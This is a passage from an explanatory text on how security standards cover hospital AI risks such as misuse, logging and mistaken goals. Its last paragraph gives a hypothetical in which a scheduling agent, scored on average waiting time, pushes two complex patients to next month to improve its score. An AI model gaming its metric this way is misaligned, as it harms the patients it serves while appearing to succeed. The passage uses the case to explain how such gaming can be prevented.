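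| Goals that differ from what developers intended | No, though it can limit the damage | The system can pursue the wrong goal through permitted actions |

Misuse is the least certain of these. The hospital can close an account that sends thousands of suspicious requests an hour. A criminal who asks for one polite letter about an unpaid bill is harder to recognise, because a clerk might ask for the same letter. A security standard can require the hospital to watch for misuse, but someone still has to describe what misuse looks like.

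Security measures can also help with problems they don't solve. If the hospital keeps a reliable log of its chatbot's answers, a pharmacist can check a sample of them for dangerous advice, and a statistician can compare how the system treats different groups of patients. But the pharmacist also needs a medical reference to judge the answers, and the statistician needs a measure of fairness that somebody has chosen.

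Mistaken goals are harder to catch, because the log may contain nothing unusual. Suppose the hospital lets an agent rearrange appointments and scores it on average waiting time in the clinic. On one day, eight patients would wait 20 minutes each and two with complicated conditions would wait 90, an average of 34 minutes. The agent moves those two to next month, and the average falls to 20. It had permission to move appointments, and nobody tampered with it. The hospital could prevent this by choosing a better score or by checking what happens to the patients who are moved. Both measures belong in a standard on risk management or testing.
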